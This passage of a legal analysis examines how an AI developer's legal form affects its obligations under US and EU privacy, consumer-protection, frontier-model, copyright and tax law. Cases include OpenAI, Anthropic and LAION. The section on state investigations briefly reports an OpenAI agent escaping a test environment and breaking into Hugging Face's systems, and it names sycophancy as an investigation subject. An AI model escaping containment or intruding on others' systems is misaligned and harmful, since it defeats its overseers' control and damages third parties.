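Even then, the Foundation could argue that "share" has the narrower meaning defined elsewhere in the same section. There, it means giving personal information to a third party to target advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses or services. Under that definition, sending conversations to a safety committee would not bring the Foundation under the act. It is unclear which meaning a court would choose, but the ordinary one seems to fit the rule's purpose better, because the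 advertising definition would let a company move data beyond the statute by passing it to a charity with the same name.

If the rule applied, Californians could ask the Foundation to disclose or delete the data it held about them. OpenAI Group must honor such requests either way, so the rule matters mainly for data that has moved to the Foundation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would also meet the control test, because it elects most of Anthropic's directors. But the rule could apply to the trust only if the trustees received users' personal information, which they don't need in order to elect directors.

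### One chatbot in five states

Suppose a 501(c)(3) charity with no affiliated company runs a chatbot. It has 200,000 users in each of California, Colorado, Oregon, Texas and Virginia, and it doesn't sell or share their data.

| State | If the charity runs the chatbot | If a PBC runs it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Not covered | Covered if its annual revenue exceeds $26.625 million |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered |
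| Oregon | Covered | Covered |
| Texas | Exempt | Covered, unless it is a small business under federal standards |
| Virginia | Exempt | Covered |

Colorado and Oregon cover the charity because it handles the data of more than 100,000 residents in each state. Colorado's act applies to organizations that do business in the state or deliver commercial products or services to its residents, so the charity might object that its free chatbot is not "commercial." That argument would be weaker if the charity charged for a premium version. Texas exempts nonprofits under section 541.002 of its Business and Commerce Code, and Virginia does so under section 59.1-576 of its code.

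The 600,000 users in California, Texas and Virginia would have no right under these laws to see, correct, delete or export the data the charity held about them. A user in Denver who told the chatbot about a depression diagnosis could require the charity to delete that information, subject to some exceptions, while a user in Houston could only ask. Users in Texas and Virginia would also lose the requirement that an organization get consent before processing sensitive data, and Californians would lose the right their act provides instead, to limit how such data is used.

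If a PBC ran the same chatbot, users in Virginia would gain these rights, and so would users in Texas unless the company was small. But California's act would not cover a PBC with 200,000 users in the state and $10 million in revenue if it did not sell or share personal data, because collecting data does not by itself meet any of the act's size tests. A company as large as Anthropic is subject to all five laws, which treat a PBC like any other for-profit company.

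ChatGPT users in Texas and Virginia keep their rights under state privacy law because the exemptions for charities cover the OpenAI Foundation but not the company that runs ChatGPT.

### Who can enforce privacy rights

State attorneys general enforce most of the comprehensive privacy laws, and users usually can't sue under them. California also has a dedicated privacy agency. California's privacy act lets individuals sue over certain data breaches, but only against a "business", so they couldn't use it to sue an exempt charity.

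Several states require the attorney general to give an organization a chance to fix a violation before suing. The requirement is permanent in Texas and Virginia but has expired in Colorado and Oregon. A charity that ignored deletion requests in Colorado could therefore face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation without first getting a chance to comply. Vermont's governor vetoed an earlier version of the state's bill, which would have let individuals sue.

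Some narrower laws let individuals sue violators, including nonprofits. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private entities, "however organized", to get a person's written release before collecting their voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. A plain recording of speech is not a voiceprint, but a nonprofit's voice assistant might create one if it learned to recognize individual users. Users who had not signed a release could sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that plaintiffs need not prove any further injury. Illinois limited the possible damages in 2024 by counting repeated collection of the same biometric from the same person by the same method as one violation.

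Washington has no comprehensive privacy law, but its My Health My Data Act covers health information outside ordinary medical care. It applies to legal entities that do business in the state or target its residents, with no exemption for nonprofits and no minimum number of users. A lab whose chatbot discussed users' symptoms would need their consent to collect their health data for anything beyond the service they requested. Individuals can sue through the state's Consumer Protection Act but must show injury to their business or property.

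### State laws on deceptive practices

A charity exempt from a state's privacy act may still have to keep its privacy promises. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and many of these laws apply to nonprofits that the FTC probably can't sue. If such a charity promised users in Texas that they could delete their data and then kept it, the state attorney general could consider a deception claim.

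States differ in how far these laws cover charities. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act includes "any nonprofit or not-for-profit person or activity" in its definition of trade or commerce. California's unfair competition law has no such clause, but it defines a person to include corporations and associations without requiring that they seek profit. A charity could still argue that its conduct was not a business practice.

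Whether Massachusetts law applies depends more on what the charity was doing. In *Linkage Corp. v. Trustees of Boston University* (1997), the state's highest court said that a charity usually isn't engaged in trade or commerce when it pursues its core mission. But it held the university liable for its conduct in a commercial dispute with a contractor that ran training programs. Under that approach, a nonprofit lab that sold access to its models would be easier to sue than one that published them free for research.

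California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they lost money or property, and they can't recover ordinary damages. Unlike private plaintiffs, attorneys general generally don't need to show that a specific consumer suffered actual harm, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a lawyer's newsletter by theinnovationattorney.

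State attorneys general have named OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, as a defendant, though EPIC left it out of its 2024 complaint to the FTC. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in June 2026, and the California Attorney General's Office did the same in November. California brought its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* under the unfair competition law and public nuisance law, and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about the safeguards around its model testing. Naming the Foundation as a defendant doesn't establish that it is liable, and it may still answer that OpenAI Group made the statements and ran the tests.

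### The multistate investigation of OpenAI

A coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on June 12 for documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and the company's models and internal policies. The Wall Street Journal's list, quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026), also included sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

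A consumer protection investigation of an ordinary company such as Meta could cover all of these subjects. New York's attorney general can investigate repeated fraud or illegality in business under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, demand evidence, and ask a court for an injunction and restitution. The coalition has no such powers. If the states conclude that OpenAI broke the law, they can negotiate a joint settlement, but any state that sues must do so under the laws available to it.

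OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and already had protections for its users, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). The Associated Press had asked a dozen attorneys general for details and had received no replies when it published that report. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026.

Other state actions soon drew more public attention. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an August 3 letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen attorneys general said that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. They told the company to preserve records and asked it to stop similar tests until it could run them safely.

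Alabama went further on August 20 with a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The subpoena requested the name of every employee who had raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state addressed it to the operating subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, but the subpoena's text, *Alabama Attorney General's Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation* (2026), defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation. This definition extended the request to the charity's records but did not settle whether Alabama could sue the charity.

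On October 14, eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main claim as deception about safety, especially children's safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Montana's suit includes a claim under state privacy law.

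The states allege that OpenAI gave a false appearance of safety, in part through its "largely abandoned non-profit status" and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A competitor that had never presented itself as a nonprofit would not face the allegation about nonprofit status. To succeed with that allegation, the states would have to show that OpenAI's statements about its structure were misleading and, in many states, that they were likely to matter to consumers.

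## Which other laws depend on a developer's legal form, and which ignore it?

Most of the newer laws on AI safety and data protection apply to a developer because of what it does or how big it is, and they have no general exemption for nonprofits. Legal form matters more in older areas of law. European copyright law gives nonprofit research bodies a copying right that companies lack, and a few American states still limit what a charity must pay the people it injures.

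### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 regulates developers of the largest AI models and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 doesn't define "person", but American statutes normally use the word for corporations as well as human beings, and Latham & Watkins reads it as "anyone" in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The definition doesn't require a profit motive, so a charity that trained such a model would qualify.

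SB 53 puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the people or organizations that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. OpenAI could not avoid these duties by moving its training into the OpenAI Foundation, because the Foundation would have to count OpenAI Group's revenue. A donor's revenue doesn't count unless the donor controls the lab. The Foundation's assets wouldn't count either, since the test measures revenue.

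The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly the same as California's law, with the same definition of a frontier developer, thresholds and affiliate rule. Its definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert", which clearly includes nonprofits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

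The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists this as a difference from SB 53. The university exemption could help Columbia or Cornell, but not Ai2 in Seattle.

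In practice, nonprofits stay outside both laws because their models are too small. Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, released in 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying those two numbers together and then by six, which gives roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eightieth of the threshold. A nonprofit that adapts a company's open model is probably outside too, because both definitions are based on the computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use".

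If a nonprofit crossed the compute threshold on a budget of $200 million, it would have to publish a short report with each new model, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers. A small company would benefit from this enforcement gap just as much as a nonprofit.

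The California and New York laws turn some of a large developer's safety promises into legal duties, whatever its legal form. If Meta or OpenAI breaks its own published framework, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This comes close to a binding safety commitment and doesn't depend on a charity or a trust. It is weaker because the developer writes the framework and can change it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

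Ownership does affect one part of the RAISE Act. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, and those that are privately held must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Based on the holdings reported in 2025, OpenAI Group would list the Foundation and Microsoft. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic might therefore list nobody, not even the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trust's shares carry no right to money and may not count as an ownership interest of that size.

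### European rules and the White House accord

The EU AI Act applies to a "provider", which it defines as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops an AI system or general-purpose model and places it on the market, "whether for payment or free of charge". The definition has no revenue threshold. European Commission guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. OLMo 2 32B exceeds that threshold but is far below the American one. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

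A nonprofit could argue that it never placed its model on the market, because under the act that requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Commission's general guide to EU product law, nonprofits can carry on commercial activity if they operate in a business-related context, but occasional supplies by charities normally don't count. The argument would have little chance of success for a lab that sells access to its models every day, but it would be stronger for one that released a single free model for other researchers.

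The exemption for open-source models is more useful to nonprofits, although companies can claim it too. A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free license doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for developers who build on the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and it loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Ai2 already publishes OLMo's training data, so its remaining duties should be light. The act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but that exemption would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model that anyone may use for any purpose.

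The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds any "controller", meaning whoever "determines the purposes and means of the processing of personal data". It covers developers outside the EU that offer services to people there, even for free. A charity whose chatbot fell outside the privacy acts of California, Texas and Virginia would have to give users in Paris the same rights as a PBC would. The GDPR lets nonprofits with political, philosophical, religious or trade union aims handle sensitive data about their own members, but this doesn't help an AI lab. Its allowances for scientific research cover privately funded research, so companies can use them too. In March 2023, when a charity controlled OpenAI through the capped-profit structure, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in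 Italy for about a month.

Six American developers also made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on September 29, 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, so the same commitments cover a charity-controlled company, a PBC and ordinary corporate groups. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Open Magazine wrote that Washington was considering giving it legal force. Board oversight will also differ between firms because they choose their directors differently.

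### Fair use in American copyright law

Courts weigh four factors to decide when fair use lets people copy protected works without permission. The first is the purpose of the use, including whether it is "of a commercial nature or is for nonprofit educational purposes". This wording refers to the use, not the developer's legal form, so a charity that trained a model on novels and sold subscriptions to it would be making a commercial use.

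A noncommercial purpose helps a fair use defense but doesn't guarantee its success. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a federal appeals court agreed that a nonprofit library wasn't acting commercially when it lent out scanned books for free, but still ruled against it, largely because its scans substituted for the publishers' own e-books.

Commercial developers have won on fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when they trained their models, although the judge in Meta's case stressed that the plaintiffs had offered little evidence of market harm. Anthropic's status as a PBC gave it no visible advantage over Meta. Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies it had kept, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

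Nonprofit status can reduce what a developer owes if it loses a copyright suit. Copyright owners can often claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work without proving a loss. A court must waive these damages if a nonprofit educational institution, library or archive had reasonable grounds to believe that its copying was fair use. A university would count as an educational institution, but a standalone lab would have to persuade the court that it is one.

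### The LAION case

EU copyright law gives research organizations their own exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. Article 3 of a 2019 directive lets them copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research, and copyright holders can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works unless the copyright holder has reserved the right. Germany put these rules into sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act.

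The leading test case on the research exception concerns LAION, a nonprofit association in Hamburg that gives away a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of the court's press release, explains how LAION built it. LAION started with an American dataset of image addresses and descriptions, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each matched its description. It discarded the poor matches and published the addresses and descriptions of the rest, but not the images. In 2021 it downloaded a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency whose website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued for an injunction.

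The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the research exception. It left open whether the general exception also applied, according to *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), a press release from the appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht.

The appeal court upheld the result on December 10, 2025, relying on both exceptions. It held that comparing a picture with its description was already data mining, because the comparison produced information about whether the two matched. The agency's prohibition counted as Kneschke's own because he sold his pictures through the agency, but German law requires an online opt-out to be machine-readable. The agency had written its prohibition in ordinary prose without mentioning text and data mining, and software in 2021 could not work out that the wording covered it (Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*).

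On the research exception, the court found that LAION pursued noncommercial purposes and that building the dataset was a methodical, verifiable step toward later knowledge. Anyone could use the dataset, including companies, and no private company had a decisive influence over LAION.

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on September 3, 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. According to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analyzing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a textbook example of data mining. Koch said that the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive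 to the EU's Court of Justice. Days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the court as poised to make a referral. The court had not ruled by early December. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), a weak source, gives December 17 as the date for its decision.

LAION won in Hamburg on both exceptions, so a company would also have won on the same facts. Nonprofit status would have decided the case if the agency had used a valid machine-readable opt-out, because LAION could still have copied the photograph for research but a company could not have.

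### The "data laundering" charge

Critics call this arrangement data laundering. The technologist Andy Baio made the charge in a 2022 essay about datasets such as LAION's. Stability AI had helped pay for LAION's work and had used its datasets to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Baio argued that a company that funds a nonprofit or a university to gather data benefits from copying that would be legally riskier if the company did it itself.

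Under German copyright law, a research organization loses the research exception if it works with a private company that has both a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. LAION says it has no such partner and publishes its results for everyone. Publishing openly avoids favoritism, but a free dataset is still worth most to the few companies that can afford to train on billions of images.

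The research exception covers only the research body's own copies. LAION publishes links rather than pictures, so a company that trains on the dataset has to download the pictures itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so. German and EU lawyers disagree about whether it has one. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. It held that section 44b covers copies made while assembling training data but not those made in training the model, according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). An appeal was pending in April 2026 (Förster, 2026).

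An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has since taken a view more favorable to developers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) considers a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar found the questions about training hypothetical but answered them anyway. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thinks Article 4 usually permits training if the developer has lawful access and doesn't use obvious pirate sites. The court often follows such opinions but isn't bound by them. If it follows this one, companies will have less need for a nonprofit intermediary, except for works whose owners have opted out.

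The charge is strongest for finished models. A nonprofit could train a model on opted-out works under the research exception and publish the weights, and a company could then use the model without downloading any of those works. The company might still be liable under the Munich court's ruling, which treats text that a model has memorized as a copy inside the model.

### Charitable immunity

American courts once barred most injury claims against charities, reasoning that donors' money should go to the charity's work. Most states have abandoned this doctrine, called charitable immunity, but some keep part of it. Massachusetts caps a charity's liability at $20,000 for most torts (wrongs for which the victim can claim compensation) committed while directly carrying out its charitable purpose. New Jersey bars people who were benefiting from the work of a charitable, religious or educational nonprofit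 from suing it for negligence.

State limits on charities' liability would rarely protect a commercial AI product. The Massachusetts cap doesn't apply to activities that are "primarily commercial in character", even if the charity spends the proceeds on its mission. A nonprofit that sold a medical chatbot to hospitals would therefore face full liability for a negligent design. If it offered the chatbot free to patients as part of its charitable work, the cap might apply, and a seriously injured patient could recover very little. In New Jersey, a patient who used the free chatbot would probably count as a beneficiary, and so couldn't sue for ordinary negligence. If someone else used the charity's model to carry out a cyberattack, the victim would not be a beneficiary, so immunity would not block the claim.

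OpenAI Group cannot claim charitable immunity through the Foundation, because the Group is a separate company that runs a business. If an injured user also sued the Foundation, the Foundation could try to claim immunity in a state that still allows it.

### The rules by legal form

| Rule | Nonprofit lab | Charity-controlled company | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue; New York exempts academic research at its own universities | Same thresholds; affiliates' revenue counts | Same thresholds; affiliates' revenue counts |
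| EU AI Act | Covered if it places a model on the EU market; lighter duties for open-source models | Same | Same |
| GDPR | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| White House accord | No nonprofit lab among the six signers | OpenAI signed; voluntary | Anthropic signed; voluntary |
| US fair use | Noncommercial use helps; educational institutions, libraries and archives may avoid statutory damages | Usually commercial use | Usually commercial use |
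| EU research exception (Article 3) | Available to research organizations, despite opt-outs | Generally unavailable | Generally unavailable |
| EU general exception (Article 4) | Available unless the owner opts out | Same | Same |
| Charitable immunity and caps | Available in some states, rarely for commercial products | Unavailable to the company | Unavailable |

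## What does tax law require of a charity that controls an AI company?

Federal tax law lets a charity control an AI company, as long as the charity serves a charitable purpose and its insiders don't enrich themselves at its expense. The law doesn't require the company's models to be safe. These rules apply directly to the OpenAI Foundation but only partly to OpenAI Group PBC, and only the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can enforce them.

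### The conditions of 501(c)(3) status

A charity has to pass an organizational test and an operational test. The organizational test requires its articles to limit it to exempt purposes and commit its assets to those purposes if it dissolves. The operational test requires it to spend its time and money mainly on work that furthers those purposes. The charity fails the operational test if more than an insubstantial part of its activity serves other purposes.

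Under these tests, a charity can reword its mission. According to Beaty's *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (2024), OpenAI's tax filings had described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The mission statement in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 mentions neither safety nor financial return. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer, told Beaty that a charity can change its plans if it reports the changes on its annual returns.

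The statute also bars a charity from letting any of its net earnings go to insiders, such as founders, directors and executives. Lawyers call this private inurement, and even a small amount breaks the rule. A charity may still pay its executives reasonable salaries and buy from them at a fair price.

The limit on private benefit also covers outsiders, but it is looser. A charity may benefit private parties if the benefit is incidental to its charitable work. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court denied an exemption to a school for campaign workers. No insider had taken any money, but nearly all the graduates went to work for Republican candidates and organizations.

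Until 1996, the IRS's main sanction was to revoke a charity's tax exemption, which punished the charity for what its insiders had taken. Congress then added section 4958, which taxes the insiders instead. The tax applies when a charity gives a "disqualified person" more than it gets in return. Disqualified persons include directors, chief executives and anyone else who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years. They also include any company in which such people together hold more than 35% of the votes.

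Suppose a charity pays $12 million for software worth $10 million, and its chief executive owns the seller. The excess benefit is $2 million. The seller must return that sum with interest and pay a 25% tax on it ($500,000). If it doesn't return the money in time, it owes a further 200% tax ($4 million). Directors who knowingly approved the deal owe 10% of the excess, but no more than $20,000 in total.

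If directors without a conflict of interest approve a deal in advance, rely on data about comparable deals and record their reasons, the IRS must presume the price was fair unless it can show otherwise.

### When a company's acts count as the charity's

Charities often put commercial work in a separate company. One reason is that a charity can owe tax on business income that isn't sufficiently related to its purpose, according to Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs*. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), the company's lawyers compared OpenAI's structure to that of the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

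The company's conduct can endanger the charity's exemption, but the risk depends on how the company is classified for tax purposes. The IRS treats a partnership's activities as those of its partners. A corporation is a separate taxpayer, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Moline Properties v. Commissioner* (1943), so the IRS attributes its acts to a charitable parent only in unusual cases, such as when the parent controls its daily affairs so closely that the corporation has no real independence.

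An LLC with several owners is taxed as a partnership unless it chooses otherwise, so OpenAI's capped-profit company probably was too. In its 2024 return, the Foundation reported taking part in a joint venture or similar arrangement with a taxable entity and following a written policy to protect its tax exemption.

The main rules for joint ventures between charities and for-profit companies come from hospital cases. Revenue Ruling 98-15, which the IRS issued in 1998, describes two nonprofit hospitals that each put all their facilities into an LLC with a for-profit partner. The hospital that kept its tax exemption chose three of its LLC's five directors, the LLC's documents put the community's health ahead of profit, and an independent firm managed the business. The hospital that lost its exemption chose only half the directors, the documents contained no such priority, and a subsidiary of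 the for-profit partner managed the business.

*St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003) fell between those examples. A Texas hospital charity had formed a partnership with the hospital chain HCA. The charity chose half of the board and had secured a commitment to charitable care in the partnership agreement, but an HCA subsidiary managed the hospitals. The IRS revoked the charity's exemption. A trial judge ruled for the charity, but the Fifth Circuit set that decision aside. It held that the partnership's charitable work was not enough if the charity had given up control to its profit-seeking partner, and sent the question of control to trial. In 2004 a jury found for the charity.

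Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, applied the same principle to OpenAI in 2024. She told Beaty that when the two sides of a joint venture conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority. On paper, the capped-profit company met that standard because the charity controlled it and its operating agreement put the mission first.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring made the hospital rules much less relevant. OpenAI Group is a corporation, so the IRS would not normally treat its business as the Foundation's own. The Foundation no longer has to show that charitable purposes take priority in every company decision. Federal tax law now constrains the company less, although the 2025 agreement with California imposes separate duties.

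### Tax on the company's profits

A PBC gets no federal tax advantage from its public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI Group pay the 21% corporate income tax on their taxable profit, as Meta does, and investors can't deduct their investments in them as charitable gifts.

The OpenAI Foundation benefits from its tax exemption as a stockholder. If OpenAI Group made $1 billion in taxable profit, it would owe $210 million in federal tax. If it distributed the remaining $790 million, the Foundation would receive about $205 million for its 26% stake and owe no tax on it, because a charity generally pays no tax on dividends. The Foundation also owes no tax on gains from selling stock.

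Royalties are usually exempt too, but not when they come from a company the charity controls and reduce that company's taxable income. Otherwise, OpenAI Group could license its own technology from the Foundation for $100 million, deduct the payment and save $21 million, while the Foundation paid nothing. Under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code, the Foundation would owe about $21 million on that royalty. A charity controls a company if it holds more than half of the stock "by vote or value". The Foundation holds far less than half by value, but it probably meets the test by vote.

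Partnerships pay no income tax themselves, so a charity that is a partner reports its share of the profit and pays tax on it if the business is unrelated to the charity's mission. The Foundation reported no unrelated business income for 2024, when OpenAI still had its capped-profit structure.

### Public charity or private foundation?

A 501(c)(3) charity is a private foundation unless it fits an exception, most often by getting enough support from the public. Private foundations face stricter rules than other charities. Congress wrote most of those rules in 1969, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of their companies. According to Eldar and Orberg (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), the relatively few limits on other charities are one reason nonprofit control of businesses has become more common in the United States.

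Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity rather than a private foundation. Charities that qualify through public support must normally get at least a third of their total support from public sources over five years. On its 2024 tax return, the Foundation reported $7.69 million in public support out of $8.87 million in total, or 86.75%. Almost all of that support came from gifts in 2020 and 2023, and the Foundation received $4,433 in 2024.

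The calculation counts gifts and investment income, but not the value of a charity's assets or any gain from selling them. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group therefore doesn't affect the result, even though the stake is worth thousands of times more than all the support the Foundation reported. Passing the test for 2024 also secured public charity status for 2025, and the Foundation's 2025 return still listed it as a public charity, according to The New York Times report that Slashdot excerpted.

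Investment income could eventually threaten the Foundation's status as a public charity. The 2020 gifts drop out of the next five-year calculation. If no new gifts replaced them, about $10 million in investment income over five years would push the Foundation's public support below one-third of its total support. About $45 million would push it below 10%, the minimum for a more flexible version of the test. If the Foundation sold some stock and held $1 billion in bonds paying 4%, it would earn $40 million a year. It could then raise more money from the public or qualify under another exception.

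Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar at UCLA, concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, though she has concerns about some of the rules that apply to public charities and private foundations.

A private foundation must generally spend about 5% of the value of its investment assets each year on grants and other charitable purposes. The foundation and its insiders together may usually own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) put the OpenAI Foundation's assets at roughly $130 billion, the value of a 26% stake in a company worth $500 billion. OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to an opinion column in Townhall.

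| If the Foundation were a private foundation | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of OpenAI | $500 billion | $852 billion |
| Value of a 26% stake | $130 billion | $222 billion |
| 5% annual payout | $6.5 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Value of the stake above 20% | $30 billion | $51 billion |

The May figures are calculated as if the Foundation still owned 26%, so they are too high if OpenAI's sales of new shares had diluted that stake. They also leave out the Foundation's rights to more shares, which were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

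The Foundation's actual giving is much smaller. It awarded about $41 million in 2025, then approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on The New York Times. A public charity has no fixed payout requirement, but a 1964 IRS ruling requires its charitable program to be commensurate with its resources. The Foundation could argue that overseeing OpenAI Group is part of that program.

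The 20% limit would be a bigger problem than it appears from the table, because it applies to voting stock, which the IRS normally measures by the power to elect directors. The Foundation's special voting rights come from a Class N share (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*), so it could sell its entire 26% and still choose nearly all of the company's directors. If it were a private foundation, it would therefore have to give up control of OpenAI Group, not just sell a few percent of the stock. An exception that Congress created in 2018 with the food company Newman's Own in mind would not help, because it requires the foundation to own all of the company's voting stock and receive all of its profit.

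The Foundation could argue that its OpenAI stock is exempt from both limits because it is a program-related investment, which a foundation makes mainly to advance its mission. But producing income can't be a significant purpose of such an investment, and it would be hard for the Foundation to show that it isn't one here, since OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Public charity status therefore makes OpenAI's structure possible. It spares the Foundation a multibillion-dollar annual payout, but it also lets a charity keep control of a major AI developer, which supporters see as the structure's main safeguard.

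### Deals with companies that OpenAI's leaders partly own

Evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI drew attention to its dealings with companies its leaders had invested in. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the restructuring published a year after the 2025 agreement, highlights three of them.

- Cerebras makes AI chips. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it about two months after the 2025 agreement. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras stock.
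- Helion is developing nuclear fusion. Altman held a stake worth about $1.7 billion while OpenAI was negotiating to buy power from the company.
- Sierra is an AI company and an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". Its chief executive, Bret Taylor, chairs OpenAI's board.

Altman had also proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, according to a letter to him from the House Oversight Committee (2026). The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Helion had fallen behind on its promises and was running short of cash, according to *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line*, a Wall Street Journal article.

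Section 4958 could apply to deals like these even though OpenAI Group, not the Foundation, would be the buyer or investor, and the Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group's equity. Under Treasury regulations, a benefit from a company the charity controls counts as a benefit from the charity, and control means owning more than half of the company's stock by vote or value. Since the Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors, it probably has control by vote.

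OpenAI could argue that voting power should include the votes other stockholders cast on matters such as mergers. If it won, the IRS would have to show that the Foundation had used the company as an intermediary to pass a benefit to an insider, which is much harder. But if the Foundation has control, the whole excess benefit counts, even though the Foundation bears only a quarter of the cost through its stake.

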